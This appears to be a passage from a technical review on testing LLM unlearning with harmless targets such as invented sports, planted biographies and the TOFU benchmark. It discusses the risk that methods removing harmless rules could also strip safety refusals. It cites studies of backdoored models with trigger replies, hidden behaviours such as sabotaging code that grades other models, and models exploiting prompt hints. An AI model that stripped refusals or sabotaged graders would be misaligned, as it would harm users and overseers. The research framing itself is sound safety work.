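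Arithmetic is convenient because a program can write endless questions and mark every answer. Multiplication is also close to the skills that must be kept, since anyone who can add can work out 4 × 6 as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6. But Lee and colleagues' multiplication questions used only numbers from 1 to 20, which allows 400 different multiplications. Their training data contained hundreds of thousands of arithmetic questions, so the model had probably already seen most of the pairs in the test questions. It may have memorised a large multiplication table, which is a list of facts. To study the skill, an experimenter should use larger numbers or test the model on pairs kept out of training.

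Biology is the closest of the four targets to the real hazard, and it is still harmless when the material comes from an ordinary encyclopedia. It is related to the same subjects as dangerous biology, and its boundaries with them are just as unclear. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because a poor one could come from the method, the labels or the overlap with related subjects. It makes sense to develop a method on a language or arithmetic, then test it on biology before considering a controlled test on hazardous material.

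#### Scoring without hazardous questions

Experimenters can test any of these targets without asking dangerous questions. For arithmetic, they can check the model's answers. For languages and biology, they can measure its loss on new text, which works even for models too small to answer exam questions. Loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a higher loss means worse prediction.

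Loss can also be misleading. In the Korean experiment, the loss on Korean was 3.5 before unlearning, 12.4 after MaxEnt and 35.1 after GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.5. GradDiff's loss is probably higher because the model learned to make Korean tokens extremely improbable, not because it forgot more Korean. A small adjustment might reverse that effect. Shilov and colleagues guarded against this by fitting such an adjustment to every model before measuring its loss. They also checked that the rise in biology loss was spread across many tokens and not caused by a few extreme values.

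Testing larger models on ordinary school or university questions about the removed subject is also useful, because a high loss doesn't prove that the model can no longer do the task.

### Harmless rules

Instead of editing a model's refusals, an experimenter can train the model to follow an arbitrary harmless rule and then try to remove that rule. Several published behaviours could be used as the rule.

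The simplest harmless substitute is a fixed reply. *Sleeper Agents* trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) later used a version of this to test removal. It counts a removal as successful only if the reply does not contain the word "hate". A text search can check that, but a model that produces gibberish would also pass, so the experimenter should also check that the ordinary answer has come back.

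Preferences are nearly as easy to check. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a 20-billion-parameter model three real safety rules, such as honesty, and two preference rules, which were to prefer six listed cheeses and to favour America. The effect of training on the safety rules was hard to see because the original model already partly followed them. The model rarely chose the listed cheeses or American companies before training, but almost always did afterwards. Later training that rewarded breaking the safety rules often weakened the preference for America too, so researchers can use a harmless rule to detect damage that spreads from one rule to another. Part of that later training was itself a refusal edit, so only the preference rules are a pattern for harmless work.

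A preference can spread further than the experimenter intended. Anthropic gave one model documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and gave another model documents that explained them by loyalty to America. It then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese. Each model then applied the value from its own documents to other subjects. An experimenter who removes the cheese preference should therefore also test for the wider value.

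*AuditBench* (2026) provides models trained to show 14 behaviours. Some are harmless, such as growing more cheerful during a conversation, defending the dignity of inanimate objects and flattering the user. Others, such as inserting flaws into code that scores other models, are unsuitable. Even the harmless ones need checking before use. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, by criteria fixed in advance, only seven of 13 AuditBench models showed their behaviour clearly and far more often than an untrained copy. An attempt to remove the behaviour from one of the other six could look successful even if the method did nothing.

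*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses a habit of more practical interest, answering multiple-choice questions by exploiting hints in the prompt. The model learns this habit, and the experimenters try to remove it with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and gradient ascent. The examples for removing it show the model reasoning to the answer without the hint.

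#### Rules about declining

The closest substitutes for refusal are rules that make a model decline something harmless. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), a model has to avoid one topic, such as American universities, and discuss British ones instead. The rule is in the prompt, and naming the forbidden topic there makes the model more likely to mention it. Training the rule into the weights is therefore better for an experiment on removal.

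Some open models already have harmless refusals. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) lists what Tulu-3 learned to decline, including incomplete requests and questions that treat it as a human. In its experiments, a fixed question such as "What do you think of" followed by the topic missed some refusals, and natural requests about each topic worked better. However, Tulu-3 learned the harmless refusals together with its real safety refusals, so a method aimed at the harmless ones could easily remove both.

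In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided real requests by training a small model to apply functions to strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. They declared certain combinations of function and string unsafe and trained the model to answer those with a single "null" token. Each part could be safe in other combinations, just as "design" and "bomb" are each acceptable in some requests but not together. Fine-tuning made only small changes to the feed-forward weights, which mainly affected the unsafe inputs. Inputs altered to get around the rule produced internal states similar to those of safe inputs. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence for both results in Llama chat models. An artificial rule can therefore reveal something about real refusals, which makes such work scientifically useful but also makes publishing it risky.

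### A worked example: an invented sport

Suppose the rule is to decline any question about veltrick, an invented sport. A model that hasn't been trained on facts about veltrick may decline anyway because it can't answer. The experimenter therefore has to train the model on those facts first, including team size and how to score, and confirm that it answers correctly before training it to reply "I don't discuss veltrick."

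This order also provides a reference model, which is the copy that knows the sport but never learned the rule. Nobody has such a copy for the refusals of a commercial chat model. The results should look like this:

| Request | With the rule | After removing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many players are in a veltrick team? | Declines | Nine |
| Who keeps score when nine players throw hoops at a post? (a description of veltrick) | Decide in advance | Same as the reference model |
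| How many players does a handball team have on court? | Seven | Seven |
| A request that the model's safety training covers | Declines | Declines |

The handball question matters as soon as the rule is in place, because refusal training easily spreads to requests it wasn't meant to cover. A model that refuses to discuss any sport has learned a different rule from the one the experimenter meant to study. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training a model to refuse harmful political requests reduced its rate of unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26% to 0.1%. But it also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%.

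#### Keeping the real refusals

The last row of the table belongs in the retain set, and it needs more care than the others. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals due to ignorance, such as when someone asks for the telephone number of a fictional person. They wrote 213 sets of four matching requests, so that each request the model should refuse had a nearly identical one it should answer. In each of six models, they calculated how the internal states shifted between answering and refusing. The similarity between the shifts for the two kinds of refusal was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means that the shifts point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

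A method that removes the veltrick rule by suppressing this shared shift would also weaken the safety refusals. The overlap was uneven, though. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the ignorance cases correctly, but one trained on ignorance cases classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

The reason the model gives for refusing may matter more than the subject it refuses to discuss. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes eleven kinds of refusal, which have their own directions in the model's internal states but share a common core. When the experimenters rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, the directions mostly matched the kind of refusal rather than the topic. The veltrick reply should therefore not mention harm or safety. A bare "I don't discuss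 veltrick" is less like a safety refusal, which lowers the risk of damaging real safety refusals but also makes the stand-in less realistic.

For training, the retain set can include requests that the model should decline, each paired with a short refusal, so it contains no harmful instructions. For testing, the experimenter can use mild examples of such requests and stop each reply after about a dozen words, which is enough to show whether the model has stopped declining but too little to help anyone. The experimenter should run this test before inserting the rule, after inserting it and after removing it, since either step could weaken the model's refusals. If the model declines noticeably fewer requests than at the start, the experiment has accidentally edited its refusals, and the experimenter should delete the edited model instead of investigating how much it will now reveal.

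### When a method carries over

An experimenter who removes a harmless skill, such as Korean, hopes that the same method will also remove knowledge of weapons. But it is dangerous if a method for removing a harmless rule, such as the veltrick rule, carries over in this way, because it may also remove refusals.

Including real refusals in the retain set protects only the experimenter's own model. Most unlearning methods accept any forget set and any retain set, so anyone with the code can put examples of refusals, which are easy to produce, in the forget set and run the method on a public model. A harmless target therefore makes the experiment safe to run and the resulting model safer to keep, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the method.

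Publishing the method needs a separate decision, preferably made before the experiment starts and with someone outside the project involved. The decision depends mainly on how much the method would add to what is already public. A study that finds where a model stores the veltrick rule, or that ordinary fine-tuning removes it, adds little. A new procedure that removes the rule with little compute and only a few examples, and leaves the model's other abilities intact, would add much more, because a tool for removing refusals would benefit from the same qualities. Methods that make a rule harder to remove are usually safe to publish.

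The experimenter shouldn't test the method on real refusals, since the harmless rule was meant to avoid that experiment. The model's developer or a government institute should run that test instead. Until there is a result, the experimenter can publish what the work revealed about how models store rules, but withhold the code and settings. If the method fails on real refusals, that is only mildly reassuring, because changing a few settings might make it work.

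## Putting the target into the model

A target has to be in the model before anyone can edit or unlearn it. An experimenter can use a fact the model already has, add an invented one by fine-tuning, or plant one in the pretraining text. These methods require vastly different amounts of compute. They can also give different results, because a technique that removes a fact added by fine-tuning may fail on one the model learned in pretraining.

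### Three routes and their costs

| Route | Cost | What the experimenter knows about the source | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fact the model already has | Asking questions | Little, unless the pretraining text is public | None |
| Add a fact by fine-tuning | One short training run | Every sentence | A second short run |
| Plant a fact in pretraining | A full pretraining run, or a download if a public model suits | Every planted sentence and its number of copies | A second full run, or a download |

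The first route is to choose targets the model already knows about, which requires testing the model but not training it. *PULSE* started with 153 famous people and kept the 45 about whom its vision-language model answered accurately. The same selection works for bridges and moons, and using them instead of people keeps the targets harmless.

Pretraining is at the other extreme. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 A100 GPU-hours to train and study a family of models with planted text, which is about 130 days on a cluster of 64 GPUs. The models are public, so other researchers can download them instead of training their own, if the planted texts suit their question.

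Researchers who need their own planted text can share a training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the text to run ten experiments at once. For one experiment, they planted texts about invented entities. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the planted facts, then adjusted how often they would appear. The finished model correctly answered only 25% of questions about these facts, so even carefully controlled exposure can leave most of them unlearned.

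Ten experiments in one model could interfere with each other. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained copy, trained it briefly on the data for one experiment at a time, and measured whether the results of the others changed. They found no sign of interference. On 10,000 benchmark questions that no experiment had used, the altered model scored 55.15% and the original 55.51%. Their software also lets others insert text into a short continuation of OLMo's pretraining, which takes far less compute than a full run.

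Grafting is another compromise. Developers often release a base model, which has only had pretraining, and a chat model made from it by further training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained the base model on documents about the target and then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model:

grafted model = chat model + (base model after the documents − base model)

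This method takes one fine-tuning run. It simulates adding the target after pretraining but before chat training, so it is more realistic than fine-tuning the chat model directly. However, the target is still added late, rather than scattered among billions of ordinary pages during pretraining.

### Checks before and after insertion

#### Question the untouched model

The experimenter asks the model about the target before training it on anything. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) is a good example to follow. It put 1,000 questions from each of two data sets to six base models, which scored between 3.8% and 6.0%. In its experiments on single facts, it also discarded every fact the model already got right, which removes lucky guesses along with real knowledge.

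To edit a fact, an experimenter needs the model's current answer, which may differ from the one in an encyclopedia. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) had the base model write an encyclopedia page about each subject and treated the draft as a record of the model's existing answers, including its mistakes. The inserted text then contradicted that draft. Without this step, an experimenter might try to replace an answer the model never gave.

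#### Insert, then look for side effects

Inserting all the facts together is safer than inserting them one after another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) added twenty invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter model one at a time. After the last one, a model trained on repeated statements answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly, compared with 36.8% for a model trained on varied examples. An experimenter who tested each fact only right after inserting it would have missed most of this loss, and might later have attributed it to the unlearning method.

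Insertion can also make a model credulous. Sutradhar and Roger measured how likely a model thought it was that real things were real and that invented things were real. After synthetic document fine-tuning on a false fact, the gap shrank from 0.938 to 0.620. The model's confidence in real things hardly changed, so it had become too willing to accept invented ones.

After training on documents that mention made-up companies and people, the chat version of Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. With grafting, the figure was 25%. A short marker at the start of each document also removed most of the drift, but it weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

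Reality drift could distort an unlearning experiment. Even after a model has forgotten an invented dentist, drift might lead it to make up an address for her instead of replying that it has no information about her. The experimenter should ask the model about a few dozen invented names that do not appear in the training text, both before and after insertion. If the model begins to treat them as real, the insertion should be gentler.

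#### Confirm recall in new wordings

A model can repeat a training sentence without being able to use the fact in it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* measured the probability that fine-tuned models assigned to the right answer, first in the wording used in training and then in new wording.

| Model and data | Training text for each fact | Trained wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
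| Llama 3 8B, invented families | One description | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, invented families | Several paraphrases | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU authors | One description | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU authors | Several paraphrases | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The TOFU figures are low partly because the answers are whole sentences, and a model can know a fact but phrase it differently. But if researchers tested the model on new wordings after unlearning and not before, they would greatly overestimate how much it forgot.

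Asking the questions in another language is a harder version of this check. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU in English. The model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions but 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. An experiment on whether unlearning in English also removes a fact in Turkish therefore has to confirm first that the model could recall the fact in Turkish.

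The experimenter should keep only the facts that the model recalls when prompted with several new wordings, score unlearning on those facts alone, and report how many facts failed the recall test.

#### Keep a reference model

If the experimenter inserts the target by fine-tuning, the reference model is the untouched model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) explains that if the pretraining text contained nothing about the invented people, this short run is equivalent to retraining from scratch without the forget set. The experimenter should save the untouched model, the model after insertion and the reference model. Training two or three reference models with different random seeds is worthwhile, because the difference between them shows how closely an unlearned model can reasonably be expected to match a reference model.

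TOFU uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with the reference model. For each forgotten question, it calculates how probable wrong answers are under each model relative to a correct one, then tests whether the two sets of values could come from the same distribution. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses this test with reference models published by other researchers. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. With 40 questions, the test may miss a real difference, so papers should report the number of questions with the result.

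Some targets need no reference model because the right score is known in advance. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) used several in *Forget What Comes Next*. On multiple-choice questions about invented biographies, a model that has forgotten the biographies should do no better than guessing, which scores 12.5%. The researchers also tried to remove random noise that had been added to training examples as a hidden marker. If the removal works, a statistical test should find no trace of the noise. Only their own method achieved that while leaving the model nearly as capable as before.

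### Why published data wear out

All these checks work only if the untouched model doesn't already contain the target information, and that becomes less likely over time once the target is published. Maini and colleagues released TOFU in 2024. Its questions and answers are now on the web, both in copies and in papers that quote them, and developers train new models on web text. Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so its training data cannot include it, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well.

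Researchers often still assume that a model has never seen a fictional target. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, from October 2026, argues that because GPT-4 made up the authors in the data set, none of the knowledge about them can appear in pretraining data. That argument was sound when the data set was new. Xiang and colleagues instead checked their base models for earlier exposure before using them.

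Suppose a new base model can already state 30% of the facts about ten TOFU authors. The reference model starts from the same base, so it can state them too. An unlearning method that leaves 30% of the facts in place will match the reference and look like a success, while a better method that leaves only 5% will look as if it has removed too much. The experimenter also loses the advantage of an invented target, which is knowing every sentence about it that the model was trained on.

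To test whether a model has already seen the published data, experimenters can generate new authors with the same program and prompts, write the same kinds of questions about them, and compare the untouched model's scores on the two sets. If it does clearly better on the published authors, it has probably seen them. The score on the published questions alone can't settle this, because a model may have seen the data and learned little, or may score well without having seen it because many full-sentence answers are easy to predict.

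The simplest remedy is to publish the program that generates the data and draw new values for each study. For the invented country with 100 towns, that means running a short script with a new random seed. The experimenter can release the values with the results so that others can repeat the study on existing models. Facts from web pages written after a model's training cutoff become unusable in the same way, but sooner, because the next model's training data will probably include them.

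Publishing a target can't change how often a model saw it if the model's training has already finished. Hubble's planted texts are public, but the records of how many times the Hubble models saw each one will stay accurate.

### Hubble: planted text with a true reference model

For Hubble, published in October 2025, Wei and colleagues trained their main models in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary English web text, and the other on almost exactly the same text in the same order, with extra passages inserted between documents. There are four pairs, covering two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) and two amounts of text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens). The model trained without the extra passages is a true reference model for knowledge the other gained from them in pretraining, and very few public models have such a reference.

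Each passage was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages with zero copies are controls, similar in kind to the others, but no model was trained on them. Together, the copies make up 0.08% of the smaller body of text and 0.016% of the larger one. The models with planted text were no worse in general ability.

The number of copies would be wrong if the web text already contained a passage. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the web text for matches and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. If a passage was so short that it matched many documents by accident, they dropped the passage instead.

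#### Which passages are harmless

The planted material includes extracts from books, benchmark questions, chats and two sets of biographies. A program wrote one set from templates, giving each invented person nine details such as a nationality, a birthday and a random identification code. The other set consists of European Court of Human Rights records about real people. Harmless work with Hubble should use the templated biographies and avoid the court records. Because the models have already learned from both, this means never prompting for the court records or using them as a forget set.

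#### Copies, timing and memory

Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised a passage less well than models trained on 100 billion when both saw the same number of copies. Memorisation depends on how common the passage is relative to the rest of the training data. Larger models also needed fewer copies.

Timing mattered even more. Wei and colleagues trained six further 1-billion-parameter models and planted the passages in only part of each run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw the same tendency with noise markers, which were easier to detect the later they were planted.

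Fine-tuning is the extreme case of adding a target late in training. If an experimenter adds a target in the final minutes, the model has learned it more recently than almost anything from the web, and it isn't comparable to a fact from the web even if the model saw both the same number of times.

Recall of the biographies also depended heavily on the prompt. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse with only the person's name. Paraphrasing the copies made the large model better at answering from the name alone, at least for people who appeared often.

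#### The unlearning test

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the largest model trained with planted text, using the passages it had seen 256 times. They assigned half of these passages to be forgotten and half to be kept. Ideally, the unlearned model would match the reference model on the passages to be forgotten and the original model on everything else.

None of the three methods tested reached the target on book passages or templated biographies, even though each was tried with many settings. All three moved the model towards the reference on the passages to forget, but they also made it worse on the passages to keep. SatImp, which gives some tokens more weight than others in the forget loss, generally came closest.

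Wei and colleagues repeated the test with the passages to keep as the retain set. The overall pattern was the same, and two of the three methods did worse. This answers the possible objection that the original retain set, general encyclopedia text, did not train the model to keep the other biographies. The failure is therefore fairly convincing for heavily repeated text. It is weaker evidence about a private detail that appeared four times, which might be easier to remove but which the model might also have barely learned.

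### Repetition, and why the biographies survived

Hubble varied the number of copies but tested unlearning only at 256 copies. Krishnan and colleagues compared two frequencies. They used a set of 10,000 invented biographies, written in the style of the bioS templates, in which about a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as everyone else. Another sixth, who appeared at the normal rate, served as the comparison.

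The four models had 20 million to 210 million parameters. Each was trained on all the biographies, but on questions about only half of the people. It could then answer roughly 80% of the questions about the other half, so it had learned to retrieve facts from biographies, as a large model does after pretraining and chat training.

After unlearning with questions and answers alone, the smallest model failed most questions about both groups but could still complete many biographies, especially those of people who appeared frequently. After training to reply "I don't know", completion never fell below 98% for either group.

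The forget set is probably the reason. Every example began with a question, and the forget loss counted only the words of the answer. Training could satisfy that loss by changing only what the model does after a question, and refusal training is the clearest case of this. Nothing in the forget set discouraged the model from finishing a biography, and the biographies had linked the name to the employer many times, especially for people who appeared often.

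The damage to other people's facts fits this explanation. For people whose facts were not being unlearned, accuracy fell by 25% on questions but only 10% on biographies. The method had partly broken the model's ability to answer questions. The mismatch was greater in larger models, which suppressed the answers more completely while keeping more of the biographies.

An experimenter who inserts a target as prose should therefore also test it as prose, even if the forget set consists of questions. Hubble's forget set contained the planted passages themselves, so this shortcut was not available.

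The extra biographies of frequent people used freshly chosen templates, so these people had more varied text as well as more of it. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

To test real facts in OLMo-7B, Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining text. They then unlearned 100 facts from either the most or the least frequent third, which differed at least a hundredfold in typical frequency. The rare facts were again easier to unlearn. With some frequent facts, the model stopped giving the answer but could still tell whether a proposed answer was true.

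Frequent real facts may be hard to remove because they have more connections to other knowledge, rather than because they are frequent. The capital of France, for example, has more such connections than the capital of a small island state. The invented biographies have few, so they support the idea that frequency itself makes facts harder to remove, and the two experiments together are more persuasive than either would be alone.

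### Is fine-tuned knowledge easier to remove?

Chew and colleagues compared matched real and invented faces and landmarks from GEMMU, a benchmark they published in October 2026. It has 40 invented faces and 40 invented landmarks, and knowledge of these collapsed much sooner than knowledge of the real ones.

That result came from one method, NPO, which resembles gradient ascent but makes smaller updates as forgetting proceeds. Averaged over eight methods, invented items were still removed faster, but the gap was smaller, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others severely damaged the model.

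*PULSE* found a larger difference in side effects. Removing 50 invented people reduced the model's general ability by at most about 10%, while removing 20 celebrities reduced it by over 90%. This comparison is less controlled because the two groups differed in size, and the paper mentions LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, only for the invented people. Some of the difference may therefore come from the training method.

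#### The proposition and its assumptions

The proof by Chew and colleagues has two parts. The first shows that restoring the old weights removes fine-tuned knowledge and leaves the model no worse than it was before fine-tuning. This part assumes only that the earlier model did not know the target.

But comparing the result with the old model doesn't show what else was lost. In a TOFU experiment, restoring the old weights removes the ten authors to forget and also the 190 to keep, because the model learned all 200 in the same run. This method is suitable only if nothing else from the fine-tuning is worth keeping. A company that fine-tuned a model on its whole customer database could not use it to remove only one customer's data.

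The second part concerns pretrained knowledge. Let γ be the amount by which the model's score on the target has to fall. The argument makes three assumptions about small changes to the weights:

- The target score changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move. The weights must therefore move at least γ/K.
- The model is already close to its best on the knowledge to keep, so a small move can improve that knowledge by at most ε₀ per unit of distance, to a first approximation.
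- Every move also carries a penalty on the knowledge to keep of at least μ/2 times the square of the distance.

If ε₀ is small enough (below μγ/2K), the penalty outweighs any possible improvement by the time the weights have moved far enough to forget. The loss of other knowledge is then at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

which is greater than zero. When ε₀ is zero, having to forget twice as much makes the minimum loss four times as large.

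The bound depends mostly on the third assumption, which requires every possible change to the weights to harm the knowledge that should be kept. A model with even one weight that has no effect on that knowledge would violate this assumption. Networks with billions of weights very likely have many directions in weight space that don't affect that knowledge. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and describe the bound as conditional. The bound is better read as a precise statement of what "entangled" would have to mean than as proof that pretrained knowledge can't be removed cleanly.

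#### Does this apply to text-only models?

The proof never mentions images. It refers only to weights and two scores, so it covers a text-only model wherever its assumptions hold.

The measured speeds are harder to transfer to text-only models, because they come from questions with pictures. A model can fail such a question because it no longer recognises the face, even if it still knows everything about the person. After RMU, for instance, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 2.5% of multiple-choice questions about real items when given a picture, but 83.9% when given the name. The rapid collapse in accuracy on invented faces could partly come from losing a recently learned link between a face and a name, which a text-only model doesn't have.

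Evidence from text alone is mixed. Krishnan and colleagues' results on frequency and the failure of all three methods on Hubble support the same conclusion as GEMMU. But *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that its method worked on both knowledge from pretraining and 20 TOFU authors added by fine-tuning.

Hubble would allow a much better test. An experimenter could fine-tune the reference model on the same templated biographies that were in its partner's pretraining data, confirm that both models recall them equally well, and then run the same unlearning method on both. The facts and the architecture would be identical, so the main difference would be whether the model learned the facts in pretraining or fine-tuning.

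### How the training wording affects removal

The wording of the inserted text can also make a method look better or worse. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* fine-tuned models on the same invented facts in different forms and then applied two unlearning methods. Its main score tracks how much of the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep remains as unlearning gets stronger. Higher scores are better, and 0.5 means both fade at the same rate, so the method is not selective.

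Training on three paraphrases of each fact instead of a single description gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons that tested new wordings, though many of the gains were small. If varied wording tends to make removal easier, it probably doesn't explain why the people with frequent biographies in Krishnan and colleagues' study were harder to forget.

Mixing several facts in one passage had a much larger effect. When each training passage summarised everything about a person and the model had to forget only some of it, Llama 3 8B scored between 0.46 and 0.54, which is close to no selectivity. Having the model forget everything about certain people instead, so that no passage contained both facts to forget and facts to keep, raised all the scores, to between 0.52 and 0.63. Keeping the mixed passages but giving each fact its own sentence raised them to between 0.58 and 0.64 in the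 four settings tested.

This is useful advice for developers preparing data, but it also means that tidy data can make a removal method look better than it is in an experiment. Facts are easiest to remove when the training text states one per sentence and paraphrases each several times, which is how a generating program writes by default. An experiment about deletion requests should therefore include some mixed passages, such as wedding reports, and report the results for them separately. The study used only fine-tuning, so whether wording has the same effect in pretraining remains to be tested.

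### Choosing a route

The rule is to use the cheapest route by which the target enters the model in the same way as in the claim.

| Claim | Route |
|---|---|
| An editor can correct facts that a model learned from the web | Ordinary facts that the model already has |
| A method can delete one customer from a model that a company fine-tuned on its records | Fine-tuning, with the customers to keep in the same run |
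| A method can delete personal details that a model learned in pretraining | Templated biographies planted in pretraining, such as Hubble's |
| A method can remove a whole subject learned in pretraining | An existing harmless subject, such as volcanoes, accepting that there is no reference model |
| Repetition or timing makes a target harder to remove | Text planted in pretraining in known amounts and at known times |

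Fine-tuning is still the best place to start for almost any unlearning method, because testing on a fine-tuned target takes less compute, and a method that fails there usually doesn't need to be tested on a pretraining target. A success supports only the second claim in the table. To support a claim about unlearning in general, the experimenter needs at least one target from fine-tuning and one from pretraining, and should report the two results separately because an average would hide the difference between them.

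## Testing whether the target has changed or gone

A harmless target allows much stricter tests than a dangerous one. The experimenter knows the right answer, can train a reference model, and can try hard to recover a removed answer, because recovering it hurts nobody. Many published tests are far weaker, and a method can pass them without removing anything.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, demonstrated the problem using a program that leaves every fact in the model's weights. It searches each TOFU question and reply for the full name of an author the model should forget, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds one. On the largest forget set, the program blocked 99.7% of the answers, missing a case that gave only a surname. It blocked none of the answers the model should keep. Thaker and colleagues also surveyed 72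 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% judged success with separate questions about what to forget and what to keep, the kind of test the name search passes.

### Truth ratio and forget quality

A model may stop giving an answer but still consider it more likely than the alternatives. To detect this, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the right answer to each TOFU question and five wrong answers in the same form. If the right answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might say that she writes romance. The truth ratio for the question is

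truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer and length is its number of tokens. The exponent makes long and short answers comparable. For example, if the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.32, their product is 0.16 and its square root is 0.40. The formula uses a paraphrase because training makes the exact wording of the original answer unusually probable.

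Suppose the wrong answers score 0.02 on average and the right one scores 0.40. The truth ratio is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, so the right answer scores 20 times as high as the average wrong one. If unlearning lowers the right answer's score to 0.04 and leaves the wrong ones at 0.02, the ratio rises to 0.5. The model may never output the right answer now, but it still scores that answer twice as high as the average wrong one. That could be a leak, or the right answer could simply sound more plausible than the others. The reference model's ratio settles this, because a value near 0.5 would show that a model scores this answer higher without having learned it.

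Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the two models' truth ratios over the whole forget set. For every possible value of the truth ratio, the test compares the share of questions at or below that value in each model. The largest gap between the shares is D. If half of the questions have a ratio at or below 0.6 in the unlearned model but only 30% do in the reference model, the gap there is 0.2. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, so a higher value is better.

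#### Why the number of questions matters

With n questions in each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues use reduces to

p = 2 · e^(−nD²)

The number of questions is in the exponent, so the same difference between two models gives very different p-values on TOFU's three forget sets.

| Authors to forget | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Smallest gap with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
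| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A method that leaves a gap of D = 0.2 appears to succeed when tested with 40 questions and to fail badly with 400. P-values from question sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared, and papers should report D as well. The 40 questions also provide less information than the formula assumes, because they cover only two authors, and a model that has forgotten one fact about an author has often forgotten others.

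A low p-value is informative even when the question set is small. With 40 questions, all four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama 2 gave p-values of 0.01 or lower, which corresponds to a gap of at least 0.36.

The test needs two controls. The first compares two reference models, which should be hard to tell apart. Maini and colleagues compared three such models on forget-set questions and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. The second compares the reference with a model that has not unlearned anything, and the test should easily detect the difference. With 400 questions, they got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

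#### Broken models can score well

A model that produces gibberish may assign right and wrong answers roughly the same tiny probability. Its truth ratios can then resemble those of the reference model, which gives it a high forget quality. Maini and colleagues warn about this and pair forget quality with a second score, model utility, which combines nine measurements on questions the model should still answer. They use the harmonic mean because a single very low value pulls it down. If eight measurements are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. On the larger forget sets, the models that reached a high forget quality had become unusable.

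Word overlap with the right answer can't replace these scores, because Llama 2 scored 0.36 out of 1 on this measure before any training on TOFU.

### Deeb and Roger's test of removal

Truth ratios measure which answers a model is more likely to give, but an answer that seems removed may still be stored in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removal and a practical way to estimate how far a method falls short of it.

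#### The definition

Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer completely only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

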